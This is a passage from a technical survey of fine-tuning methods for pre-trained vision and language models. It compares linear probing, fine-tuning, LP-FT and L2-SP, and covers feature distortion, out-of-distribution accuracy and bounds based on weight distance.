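Without DomainNet, linear probing's average OOD lead shrinks from about 7 points to 5, though the other results still mostly favour it. DomainNet is also a poor example of a trade-off, since linear probing was better there on ID data too (89.4% against 84.5%), possibly because the training set has only about 20,000 images.

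Early stopping helped only a little, as the theory predicts. When the researchers chose the learning rate and stopping time by OOD accuracy, which isn't normally possible, fine-tuning improved to an average of 61.3% and linear probing to 67.1%. The ranking of the two methods changed only on FMoW, where fine-tuning moved ahead by 3 points.

### Where fine-tuning does better

The theory requires a large distribution shift and good pre-trained features, and linear probing lost its advantage over fine-tuning where either was missing. Fine-tuning did better on the two mildest shifts, ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, and its lead on CIFAR-10.1 was nearly 10 points.

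To test the importance of good features, Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with a weaker model, pre-trained with the older MoCo-v1 method, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. Fine-tuning reached 96% ID and 71% OOD accuracy, compared with 92% and 66% for linear probing. Both did worse than with MoCo-v2, but linear probing lost more because it can't change the features. Whether to freeze the features therefore depends on how well they already suit the task, and ID accuracy after linear probing gives some indication of that. FMoW is a doubtful case because linear probing reached only 49.1% ID accuracy there, compared with 56.5% for fine-tuning.

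### How far the features moved

Kumar and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by measuring how far each image's feature vector moved during training. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved ID features by 0.0188 on average and OOD features by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009, almost twenty times less. ID features also moved further than OOD features on CIFAR-10, Entity-30 and DomainNet, but not on FMoW, where ID features moved by 0.049 and OOD features by 0.056.

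On Living-17, OOD features moved 89% as far as ID features. The linear model correctly predicts that OOD features move less, but it also predicts that features outside the training directions don't move at all. The 11% difference in average distance seems too small to explain much by itself, although average distance would not show whether the two sets of features moved in different directions. The measurements therefore support a loose version of the theory, in which ID and OOD features drift apart, better than the strict version.

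### Linear probing, then fine-tuning

LP-FT had the best average accuracy both ID and OOD, and it matched or beat the other two methods on every OOD test set within the error margins. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning doesn't come only from higher ID accuracy. When Kumar and colleagues compared models from the CIFAR-10 runs with the same ID accuracy, 97.2%, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and fine-tuning scored 81.8%, so LP-FT has clearly higher effective robustness.

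The formal argument for LP-FT is much weaker than the one against ordinary fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues proved that LP-FT keeps OOD error at zero, but their proof covers only perfect pre-trained features, where the probed head is already perfect and fine-tuning changes nothing, as in the worked example. For imperfect features, they proved a lower bound on the error of ordinary fine-tuning but no upper bound on that of LP-FT.

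Part of LP-FT's empirical advantage may also come from lower learning rates. It usually did best on ID data at lower rates than fine-tuning did, and on ImageNet the researchers searched a range ten times lower for it (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, versus 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³). Lower rates also preserved OOD accuracy in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments with CLIP.

On Living-17 they compared LP-FT with other ways of protecting the features:

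| Method (Living-17) | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 92.4 | 58.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on weight distance | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuning with a ten times faster head | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Side-tuning | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| Linear probing | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

The penalty was applied to the layers below the head. A faster head gives the features less time to change before the head fits. Side-tuning freezes the pre-trained network and adds the output of a second network, which learns the task. The penalty and the faster head each recovered about half of the OOD accuracy that fine-tuning loses relative to linear probing, without reducing ID accuracy. These results come from one dataset and one pre-trained model, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. With two CLIP models on the same dataset, linear probing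 beat LP-FT on OOD data by 1.5 points, though LP-FT still did much better than ordinary fine-tuning.

The workshop abstract *Fine-Tuning without Distortion* extends the argument to text models such as BERT. It recommends tuning selected parts of a model, such as the embedding layer that turns words into vectors, to preserve what the model learned in pre-training.

### How much the starting head explains

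Two fine-tuned versions of CLIP's ViT-B/16 suggest that the starting head matters a good deal. Kumar and colleagues' version started from a random head and reached 81.7% on ImageNet, 52.4% on ImageNet-R and 27.8% on ImageNet-A. Wortsman and colleagues' version started from the caption head and had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but scored 13 points higher on ImageNet-R and 9 points higher on ImageNet-A. The training recipes also differed, so the head may not account for the whole gap.

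A good starting head is not enough, though. Wortsman and colleagues' larger CLIP model also started from the caption head and still lost accuracy under shift, and in a later comparison LP-FT did not help CLIP on ImageNet. In the linear example, the features stay fixed because the probed head leaves no training error, but real heads almost always leave some.

### What moves features in a deep network

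Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to networks that are not linear. They used the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near the starting point. If g(x) stands for the features of an input x, one pass of fine-tuning changes them by approximately

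g(x) − g₀(x) = η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

Here η is the learning rate and V₀ is the head at the start of fine-tuning. The error vector δᵢ is the correct answer for training example i (1 for the right class and 0 for the rest) minus the predicted probabilities. The kernel K(x, xᵢ) measures how much a weight update made for xᵢ also changes the features of x.

In the linear network, K(x, xᵢ) is xᵀxᵢ times the identity matrix. It is zero for any x orthogonal to all the training inputs, which reproduces the result of Kumar and colleagues. In a deep network it will rarely be zero, even for quite different images, which is probably why OOD features moved almost as far as ID features on Living-17.

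Probing first keeps the features in place because it shrinks the errors δᵢ before fine-tuning begins. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) call the average size of these errors at the start of fine-tuning the "energy" available for changing features. They derive a rough limit on feature movement that is proportional to this energy. Probing for longer reduces the energy, so the features change less.

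Whether small changes are desirable depends on how close the pre-trained features are to ideal, and Ren and colleagues do not assume that they are close. For a model pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on STL, validation accuracy was highest when they stopped probing before the head had converged. The features changed erratically without probing and hardly adapted when the head had fully converged.

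They also trained a small network seven times with different lengths of probing, then swapped heads between the finished models. Heads from the other runs did not fit the two feature networks with the least probing, but were largely interchangeable among the rest. A little probing therefore seems enough to keep features broadly compatible with the original ones. These experiments measured accuracy on the new task without a distribution shift, so we can't infer from them how long to probe for the best OOD accuracy.

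### Large heads, and a test on text

Tomihari and Sato emphasise another consequence of the formula. Feature changes grow in proportion to the size of the head V₀, but the resulting changes in class scores grow with its square, because the head appears once in the update and again when it turns features into scores. A model with a large head can therefore fix its errors with smaller changes to the features. Probing makes the head much larger. When RoBERTa, a text model, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the norm of the head rose from 0.78 to 31 during probing but barely changed in ordinary fine-tuning.

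A large head can also make a model overconfident. On the same task, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence band was 64 percentage points after LP-FT and 53 after fine-tuning. Dividing all class scores by a constant chosen on validation data, which doesn't affect accuracy, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points.

Tomihari and Sato also trained RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews and tested it on three other sentiment datasets. The last column shows how far the features of the Amazon reviews moved.

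| Method (RoBERTa) | Amazon (ID) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 | Feature movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 | 19.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 2.3 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 11.6 |

Linear probing did worst on all three OOD datasets, by almost 16 points on SST-5. RoBERTa's frozen features are apparently not good enough for this task, as with MoCo-v1. LP-FT moved the features about an eighth as far as fine-tuning, but its average OOD accuracy was only 0.7 points higher (57.1% against 56.4%), which is within the variation between runs. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a learned low-rank matrix to them, moved the features five times as far as LP-FT and had the highest OOD average, 58.3%.

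These results fit poorly with the idea that less feature movement means better OOD accuracy. They don't contradict the theorem, which assumes good features, but they suggest its conditions often fail for a text model of this kind. The kernel analysis is also limited, since it covers a single pass through the data and assumes the weights stay close to their starting point.

### Features that the task still needs

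Probing may also produce a head that relies on the wrong features. Networks tend to use the simplest feature that fits the training data (simplicity bias), and a head that does so may fail when that feature stops being informative. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) therefore modifies the probing stage of LP-FT. One variant averages several heads that rely on different features, and others make probing harder so that the head uses more complex features.

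In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied when a network can reuse its features and still improve them. They used diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own weights in both layers. Among the solutions that fit the data, fine-tuning such a network finds the one with the lowest total penalty, and pre-training can make the penalty smaller for some inputs than for others.

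They found four regimes, depending on the size of the random weights before pre-training. In two of them, fine-tuning doesn't use the pre-trained features. In the third it reuses the features but hardly changes them, and in the fourth it reuses and improves them. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers favoured the fourth regime, which helped when the new task needed only some of the old features. A model's tendency to keep its features may therefore depend partly on choices made before pre-training. This effect can't appear in the linear network of Kumar and colleagues, because with a single output it favours the same solutions whether or not its features change much.

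*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task for which the pre-trained features are correct but incomplete. The target function is a sum of m + 1 units, each outputting max(0, wᵀx) for its own direction w. The pre-trained network already has m of these units, plus a spare unit that is very small and points in a random direction.

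LP-FT works less well when the pre-trained network has no unit for a feature the new task needs. During probing, the best head compensates for the missing feature by giving the m correct units the wrong weights. Once fine-tuning begins to learn the feature, those weights have to change back, and the correct units change with them. In a simulation with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, LP-FT did well at first and then got worse. Boursier and Flammarion measured the damage by refitting the head to the pre-training task. They found that LP-FT had damaged the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning, so probing had only delayed the distortion.

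Two alternatives preserved the old features and learned the new one. The first trained the head much faster than the layer below it, so that the head always fits the current features. The spare unit then turns quickly towards the missing direction because it is so small, while the larger units hardly move. Boursier and Flammarion proved that, in the limit of an infinitely fast head and a vanishingly small spare unit, the number of examples needed grows with the input dimension d but not with m, as long as d is much larger than m². Learning everything from scratch would take at least on the order of m·d examples.

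The other alternative was L2-SP, which penalizes squared distance from the starting weights. It worked well when the penalty covered only the weights below the head, and much worse when it also covered the head, which needs to change. Both methods took many more passes through the data than LP-FT to reach their best results.

On Living-17, by contrast, LP-FT beat both a faster head and a distance penalty. The model in that experiment had already been pre-trained on unlabelled photographs from ImageNet, the source of Living-17, so it probably had few features left to learn. The faster head also trained only ten times faster than the rest of the model, whereas the proof assumes an infinite ratio. Boursier and Flammarion measured error on new data from the fine-tuning distribution, so their simulation shows which methods preserve old features but not how much that helps under a distribution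 shift.

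## What weight distance can and cannot say about a model's behaviour

L2-SP and similar penalties assume that a model whose weights are nearly the same as the pre-trained ones will behave in nearly the same way. Let J(x) be the derivative of the model's output on input x with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. It has a row for each output and a column for each weight. For small changes in the weights,

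f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + J(x)(θ − θ₀),

and so, to the same approximation,

‖f(θ; x) − f(θ₀; x)‖ ≤ ‖J(x)‖ · ‖θ − θ₀‖,

where ‖J(x)‖ is the largest factor by which J(x) can stretch a vector.

The right-hand side caps how much fine-tuning can change the output. This bound holds for every input, including inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, which is the main theoretical reason to expect weight distance to matter for OOD accuracy. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its answer stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the top two. If the pre-trained model classifies a sketch correctly by a wide margin, a small enough change in the weights won't alter its answer.

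The cap is looser for some inputs than for others because it depends on ‖J(x)‖, which varies with x. This norm could be larger for OOD inputs, and we can't check that with ID data alone.

### How far the approximation holds

The two-input linear network from the previous section shows how the approximation can fail. Fine-tuning moved its weights by 0.98, and the first-order formula gives a change in output of 0.625 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is exact for (0, 1), but on (1, 0) the output changed by 1, which is more than the cap of 0.69. The 0.375 that the formula leaves out is a second-order term, the change in v times the change in b₁.

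For large models, the evidence for the approximation is mixed. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that it has been proved for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, but has only empirical support for pre-trained language models. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often showed first-order behaviour when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word.

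Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that it does not always do so, and show that a pull towards θ₀ helps. With squared error and a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², they prove that after training for time t

‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2 · Lip(f) · ‖f(θ₀; X) − Y‖ · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ.

Lip(f) limits how fast the outputs on the training set X can change with the weights, and ‖f(θ₀; X) − Y‖ is the model's error on that set before fine-tuning. Without a penalty, the last factor becomes t, so the limit grows for as long as training continues. With a penalty, that factor never exceeds 1/λ. The limit is also proportional to the initial error, which agrees with the finding that a well-fitted starting head leads to smaller changes. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also bound the gap between the fine-tuned model and its first-order approximation,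 but that bound keeps growing with t even with the penalty, so it is most useful for short runs.

There is also a cap that needs no first-order approximation. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved it for networks of L layers with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. If Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i and Uᵢ is the change in it, then for every input of length at most B

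‖f(θ; x) − f(θ₀; x)‖ ≤ e · B · (∏ᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖) · Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖ / ‖Wᵢ‖,

as long as no layer changes by more than a fraction 1/L of its own size. The norms here are spectral norms (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector). What counts is how much each layer moves relative to its size, not the total distance.

If each layer of a ten-layer network changes by 1%, the cap on the change in output is 27% of B · ∏‖Wᵢ‖, the largest output possible given the layers' weight norms. Real outputs are usually much smaller than this maximum, so the cap can easily exceed the output itself.

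### Sensitivity to changes in the input

Tian, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning*, connect distance to robustness in another way, using the difference between the fine-tuned and pre-trained models, Δh(x) = h_f(x) − h₀(x). If h₀ changes by at most L₀ per unit of change in the input, and Δh by at most L_d, then the fine-tuned model changes by at most L₀ + L_d. For a single linear layer, they show that limiting how far each row of the weight matrix moves can enforce any chosen L_d. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) adds the constants in the same way for fully fine-tuned language models, assuming that the inputs are bounded and both models are Lipschitz continuous (their outputs change at a limited rate).

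Low sensitivity to input changes is a fairly weak argument for OOD accuracy. A model that gives the same answer to every input has zero sensitivity, whether or not that answer is right. A photograph and a sketch of the same dog also differ in most of their pixels, so even a small Lipschitz constant allows quite different outputs for the two images.

### Staying close also preserves errors

Limiting the distance from the pre-trained weights limits improvements as much as damage. At zero distance, the fine-tuned model has the pre-trained model's OOD accuracy, which is high for CLIP on sketches but low on satellite images. To first order, changing the output on x by Δ requires moving the weights by at least Δ/‖J(x)‖, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the weights, so a tight enough limit on distance makes some corrections impossible.

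*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) expresses the drawback of staying close to the pre-trained weights θ₀ as a bias term. If training can only search within a radius r of θ₀, the bias is the lowest loss inside that radius minus the lowest loss anywhere. More fine-tuning data cannot remove it. The paper bounds the bias using the difference between the pre-training and fine-tuning distributions, so a task very unlike pre-training may need a larger radius.

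### The direction of movement

A large distance makes harm possible but doesn't imply it. The change in output reaches the cap only if the weights move in the direction that J(x) stretches most, and movement at right angles to every row of J(x) has no first-order effect. Large networks have many such directions. For example, in a network with 100 million weights and 1,000 class scores, the scores on 10,000 test images depend, to first order, on at most 10 million independent directions. The weights could move in at least 90 million other independent directions without affecting any of those scores to first order.

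However, plain gradient descent moves the weights along combinations of the rows of J(xᵢ) for the training inputs xᵢ, not in random directions. These rows are the directions that change the model's output on the training data. The effect on an OOD input x then depends on the overlap J(x)J(xᵢ)ᵀ, which is the neural tangent kernel again, for outputs instead of features. Two runs that move the weights the same distance can therefore harm OOD performance by quite different amounts.

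A single ReLU unit with two weights, f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁x), shows how badly weight distance can mislead. Its weights start at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), so it outputs x for positive x.

| New weights | Distance from (1, 1) | Output for x > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.14 | 0.99x |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.14 | 1.21x |
| (1, −1) | 2 | −x |
| (10, 0.1) | 9.04 | x |

The small moves to (1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1) are equally long, but one changes the output by 1% and the other by 21%. The move to (1, −1) reverses the sign of the output. The move to (10, 0.1) is more than four times as long as the move to (1, −1) but leaves the output unchanged.

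Dinh et al. (2017) described the general form of this symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying the weights going into a ReLU layer by any positive number α and dividing the weights coming out of it by α doesn't change the function the network computes. Because α can be arbitrarily large, the weights of two models that compute the same function can be any distance apart.

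In practice, training is unlikely to move the weights this way. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant (the one-unit version of the conserved quantity in the previous section), so it can't get from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). It can't reach (1, −1) either, because it would have to pass through (0, 0), where the gradient is zero. Larger steps, weight decay and optimisers such as AdamW all break the conservation law, but probably not by enough to produce such an extreme rescaling. The example therefore gives more reason to distrust distance comparisons between models trained in different ways than between checkpoints from one run.

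*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) proposes a distance that rescaling doesn't affect. To compute it, one multiplies the weights along each path from input to output, then compares the two networks' lists of products. The single unit has one path, with product w₁w₂, so the distance from (1, 1) is 0 for (10, 0.1) and 2 for (1, −1). Gonon and colleagues prove that the output on an input x changes by at most this distance times max(‖x‖_∞, 1), where ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry of x.

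Their theorem requires that no weight changes sign, which excludes the move to (1, −1). The condition is necessary because the weights (−1, −1) have the same product as (1, 1) but make the unit output 0 for every positive x. A long fine-tuning run may well flip the signs of small weights. The theorem covers ResNets but not attention, so it doesn't apply to the vision transformers in most of the CLIP experiments. Some language-model research avoids these problems by measuring the change in outputs directly.

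### Bounds on in-distribution error

Learning theory gives another reason to stay close to θ₀: doing so reduces overfitting. A generalisation bound states that a model's expected loss on new examples is at most its training loss plus a term that shrinks as the number of training examples, n, grows. This term is larger when training could have chosen from a larger set of models, and confining the weights to a small region around θ₀ makes that set smaller.

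Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, let Dⱼ be the furthest that layer j may move and Bⱼ the largest size its weights may have. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + 4√(log 2d) · cρC · Σⱼ(Dⱼ/Bⱼ) · ∏ⱼ 2Bⱼ / √n + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

Here d is the number of input dimensions, c is the number of classes, C is the largest value an input can contain, and ρ limits how steeply the loss changes with the output. Gouk and colleagues measure Dⱼ and Bⱼ with the MARS norm (maximum absolute row sum). Distance in this norm is the largest total absolute change in the weights going into any one unit. They also prove a version for Euclidean distance, but in convolutional networks it has extra factors that grow with feature-map resolution, so they argue that the MARS norm suits such networks better.

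The product ∏ 2Bⱼ makes the bound far too loose to use as a numerical guarantee. Suppose a model has 18 layers with Bⱼ = 1, each layer moves by 1%, and there are a million training examples. Even if c, ρ, C and the logarithmic factor √(log 2d) were all 1, the middle term would be about 189, whereas the loss can't exceed 1. Such bounds are more useful for identifying which quantities to control.

Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, use a PAC-Bayes argument, which treats the weights as random. One chooses a distribution centred on θ₀ before seeing the fine-tuning data, and another centred on the fine-tuned weights afterwards. The bound depends on the KL divergence between them. If both are normal distributions with standard deviation σ in every direction, the divergence is ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²), which is how squared distance enters.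 A model that tolerates more noise in its weights allows a larger σ, and so a smaller penalty for the same distance. Their bound is

expected loss ≤ training loss + ε + C₂ √( [ (36/ε²) · C₁² · H · log(4LHC₂) · (Σᵢ ∏_{j≠i} (Bⱼ + Dⱼ))² · Σᵢ Dᵢ² + 3 ln(n/δ) + 8 ] / n ),

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here ε is any small positive number, C₁ limits the length of the inputs, C₂ is the largest possible loss and H is the largest layer width. Bᵢ now limits the spectral norm of layer i before fine-tuning, and Dᵢ is the Euclidean distance that the layer may move.

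Li and Zhang then measured distance and tolerance to noise. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet on seven image datasets, the weights moved only a little relative to their original size, and the top layers moved much further than the bottom ones. They also added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. With this noise, the average training loss on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, was 1.45 for a model fine-tuned from pre-trained weights and 3.77 for one trained from random weights. Pre-training therefore seems to help with both factors in the bound.

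Neither bound takes account of the direction in which a layer moves. Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, include it by weighting the movement by the curvature of the loss. Let vᵢ be the change in layer i, written as a vector, and Hᵢ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to that layer's weights. Hᵢ⁺ keeps only the directions of positive curvature. With probability at least 0.99,

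expected loss ≤ (1 + ε) · training loss + (1 + ε) · √C · Σᵢ √ℋᵢ / √n + O(n^(−3/4)),

where ℋᵢ is the largest value of vᵢᵀHᵢ⁺vᵢ over all examples and C is the largest possible loss. For the case where one only knows that layer i moved by at most αᵢ, Ju and colleagues give the limit ℋᵢ ≤ αᵢ² · Tr[Hᵢ⁺], where the trace adds up the curvature in all directions and takes its largest value over all examples. Suppose that a layer has two weights with curvatures 100 and 0.01. Moving by 1 gives ℋ = 100 along the steep direction and 0.01 along the flat one, but the limit based on distance is 100.01 for both.

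Ju and colleagues found that, across seven fine-tuning methods, their measure correlated well with the gap between training and test loss and was similar to it in size. This makes the measure considerably more realistic than the earlier bounds. *LENSLLM* (2025) extends the approach to transformers.

Curvature weighting doesn't solve the rescaling problem because, as Dinh and colleagues show, rescaling also changes the Hessian. For the single unit with squared error on one positive input x, the curvature-weighted measure Σ√ℋᵢ is about 14x for the harmless move to (10, 0.1) but only 2.8x for the move to (1, −1).

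### From in-distribution to out-of-distribution error

All of these bounds concern test examples drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. A model fine-tuned on photographs could satisfy any of them and still misclassify every sketch. Extending them to OOD error requires a further assumption about how the OOD data relate to the ID data.

The bounds also don't depend on whether θ₀ was a good model. θ₀ only has to be independent of the fine-tuning data, so it could be a set of random weights. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) makes this explicit for a similar bound, which depends on distance from the initialisation but not on how well the initial model performs. Good pre-training improves such bounds only by letting the model fit the new task with less movement, and the robustness that CLIP already has on sketches doesn't affect them.

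Some recent bounds add a term for distribution shift. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, prove that

expected test loss ≤ training loss + C √( [KL(π_train ‖ π_pre) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8] / (2n − 1) ) + C · TV(D_test, D_train),

where π_pre and π_train are distributions over the weights before and after fine-tuning, and C is the largest possible loss. TV is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two data distributions give to the same event.

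The shift term doesn't contain the weights, so staying close to θ₀ can improve this bound only by reducing ordinary overfitting. With enough fine-tuning data, the KL term vanishes and the bound gives no reason to stay close. It can't explain why fine-tuned CLIP gains accuracy on ImageNet while losing it on sketches. The total variation between photographs and sketches is also close to 1, so the shift term is almost as large as the largest possible loss.

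Liu and colleagues apply the bound to milder shifts, between easier and harder mathematics problems. Fine-tuning a small language model on the easiest, middle and hardest thirds of one dataset gave scores of 61.1%, 68.3% and 61.7% on a standard test. They interpret this to mean that harder training problems resemble the hard test problems more closely but require a larger change to the model. If so, moving further from θ₀ is sometimes worthwhile. They present this explanation as a way of reading the bound, and did not prove that harder data increase the KL term.

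*The Geometry of Robustness* bounds the largest of a model's ID, OOD and adversarial losses. Its bound includes ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2nσ²), a curvature term, a measure of how much the three kinds of data differ, and λ*, the error of the best single model for all of them. The distance term again shrinks as n grows. The curvature term depends on the worst-case loss itself, so one can't calculate it from ID data. The measure of difference is also intractable for neural networks, so the paper replaces it with a limit based on how far the average features of each class differ between the kinds of data. Fine-tuning can change this limit by distorting the features. The paper also measures a correlation between distance and lost zero-shot accuracy, but this correlation doesn't follow from the bound.

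A more direct OOD bound comes from the cap on output change. If the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of change in the output, then to first order

L_ood(θ) ≤ L_ood(θ₀) + ρ · E_ood[‖J(x)‖] · ‖θ − θ₀‖.

This bound starts from the pre-trained model's OOD loss, so it is informative when θ₀ is already robust. Adding fine-tuning data does not remove the distance term. The bound limits how much robustness fine-tuning can destroy, but it does not show that staying close to θ₀ will improve on it.

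*Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift* (2025) proves a related result without the first-order approximation, for classifiers that differ only in their last layer. The new classifier's error on a target distribution is at most the old classifier's error on the source distribution, plus a term for the distance between the two distributions, plus a constant times the largest singular value of the change in the last layer. Here too, the last term doesn't shrink with more data. But the result assumes frozen features, so it doesn't cover full fine-tuning, which can distort the features.

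## Penalties and projections that keep weights near their start

Lower learning rates and shorter training reduce weight distance only as a side effect. Fine-tuning can also limit the distance directly, either with a penalty that grows as θ moves away from θ₀ or with a fixed maximum distance.

### L2-SP and ordinary weight decay

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed L2-SP as the standard baseline for fine-tuning (SP stands for "starting point"). It adds the squared distance from θ₀ to the training loss L:

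L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

Ordinary weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² instead, which pulls every weight towards zero. Zero is a reasonable target for a network that starts from random numbers, but in fine-tuning this pull gradually erases pre-trained weights that don't need to change for the new task. A new head has no pre-trained weights, so Li and colleagues pull its weights towards zero, with a separate penalty strength.

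To see what the penalty does, suppose that the training loss is a quadratic bowl with its minimum at θ*. Let h be the curvature along one of the bowl's principal directions, and let θ, θ₀ and θ* stand for positions along that direction. The penalised loss is then (h/2)(θ − θ*)² + (λ/2)(θ − θ₀)², and its minimum is at

θ = θ₀ + [h / (h + λ)] · (θ* − θ₀).

The weights therefore move a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way to their optimum. In the following example, λ = 1, the pre-trained value is 2, and the optimum is 3.

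| Curvature h | Share of the way to the optimum | L2-SP ends at | Weight decay ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 2.91 | 2.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 2.09 | 0.27 |

L2-SP and weight decay give similar results along the steep direction. Along the flat one, L2-SP keeps the weight near its pre-trained value, while weight decay shrinks it most of the way to zero. L2-SP thus mainly blocks movement that would hardly lower the training loss. This could help OOD accuracy, since a direction that barely affects the loss on photographs may strongly affect it on sketches.

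The penalty gives little protection in directions where the fine-tuning loss curves steeply. If fine-tuning pushes the weights strongly toward a change that reduces accuracy on sketches, a penalty of λ = 1 still allows 91% of that change. A penalty strong enough to block it would also block useful changes in directions of similar curvature.

Stopping early has a similar effect to L2-SP. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent reaches the optimum along the steep direction in one step but covers only 9.6% of the distance along the flat one in ten steps. A penalty may therefore add little to a short run. Real networks don't have constant curvature, and fine-tuning rarely runs all the way to the minimum.

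### Results on the new task

Li and colleagues fine-tuned ResNets on small image datasets. They started from a model pre-trained on scenes (Places 365) for MIT Indoors and from one pre-trained on ImageNet for the other datasets. They also measured forgetting by putting the original head back on the fine-tuned network and testing it on the pre-training task.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Points lost on old task, weight decay | Points lost on old task, L2-SP |
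|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP improved accuracy on every dataset and reduced forgetting by at least two thirds. The gain on Caltech was larger with fewer images. The Stanford Dogs result is less reliable because that dataset overlaps with ImageNet, as Gouk and colleagues point out, so the model may have seen some test images in pre-training. None of these experiments measured out-of-distribution accuracy.

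Li and colleagues also tried penalising changes to each weight according to its importance for the old task, estimated with the Fisher information (roughly, how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to that weight). This reduced forgetting by about another half point but did not improve accuracy on the new task. Penalties on absolute instead of squared distance, which can hold some weights at exactly their pre-trained values, did worse. Their gradient jumps at θ₀, where training starts, and stochastic gradient descent handled this badly.

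Freezing the first layers improved fine-tuning with weight decay considerably, but no choice of frozen layers matched L2-SP with nothing frozen.

### When L2-SP loses to weight decay

Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021) found in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification* that L2-SP can also do slightly worse than weight decay. They fine-tuned an Inception v4 network pre-trained on ImageNet. They judged how well the pre-trained features suited each dataset by comparing a classifier trained on the frozen features with a network trained from scratch.

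| Dataset (accuracy in %) | From scratch | Frozen features | Fine-tuning, weight decay | Fine-tuning, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 256 | 67.2 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| Textures (DTD) | 66.8 | 74.6 | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| Cars | 92.7 | 64.2 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| Aircraft | 88.8 | 59.9 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

L2-SP helped on the two datasets where frozen features beat training from scratch, and hurt a little on the two where they did not. Its effect seems to depend on whether the pre-trained features are useful for the task, although four datasets can't settle this. A common explanation, how similar the new images are to the pre-training images, does not fit these results well. Plested and colleagues picked the texture dataset because it is very different from ImageNet, and L2-SP still helped there. Their numerical measure of similarity also predicted the results poorly, with values between 0.54 and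 0.57 for all four datasets.

Applying L2-SP only to the lower layers, and ordinary weight decay to the upper ones, removed the disadvantage. Accuracy was 94.6% on Cars and 93.9% on Aircraft, about the same as with weight decay on every layer. The upper layers apparently had to move away from their pre-trained values on these tasks, while the lower layers could stay close to theirs without reducing accuracy.

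### Hard limits

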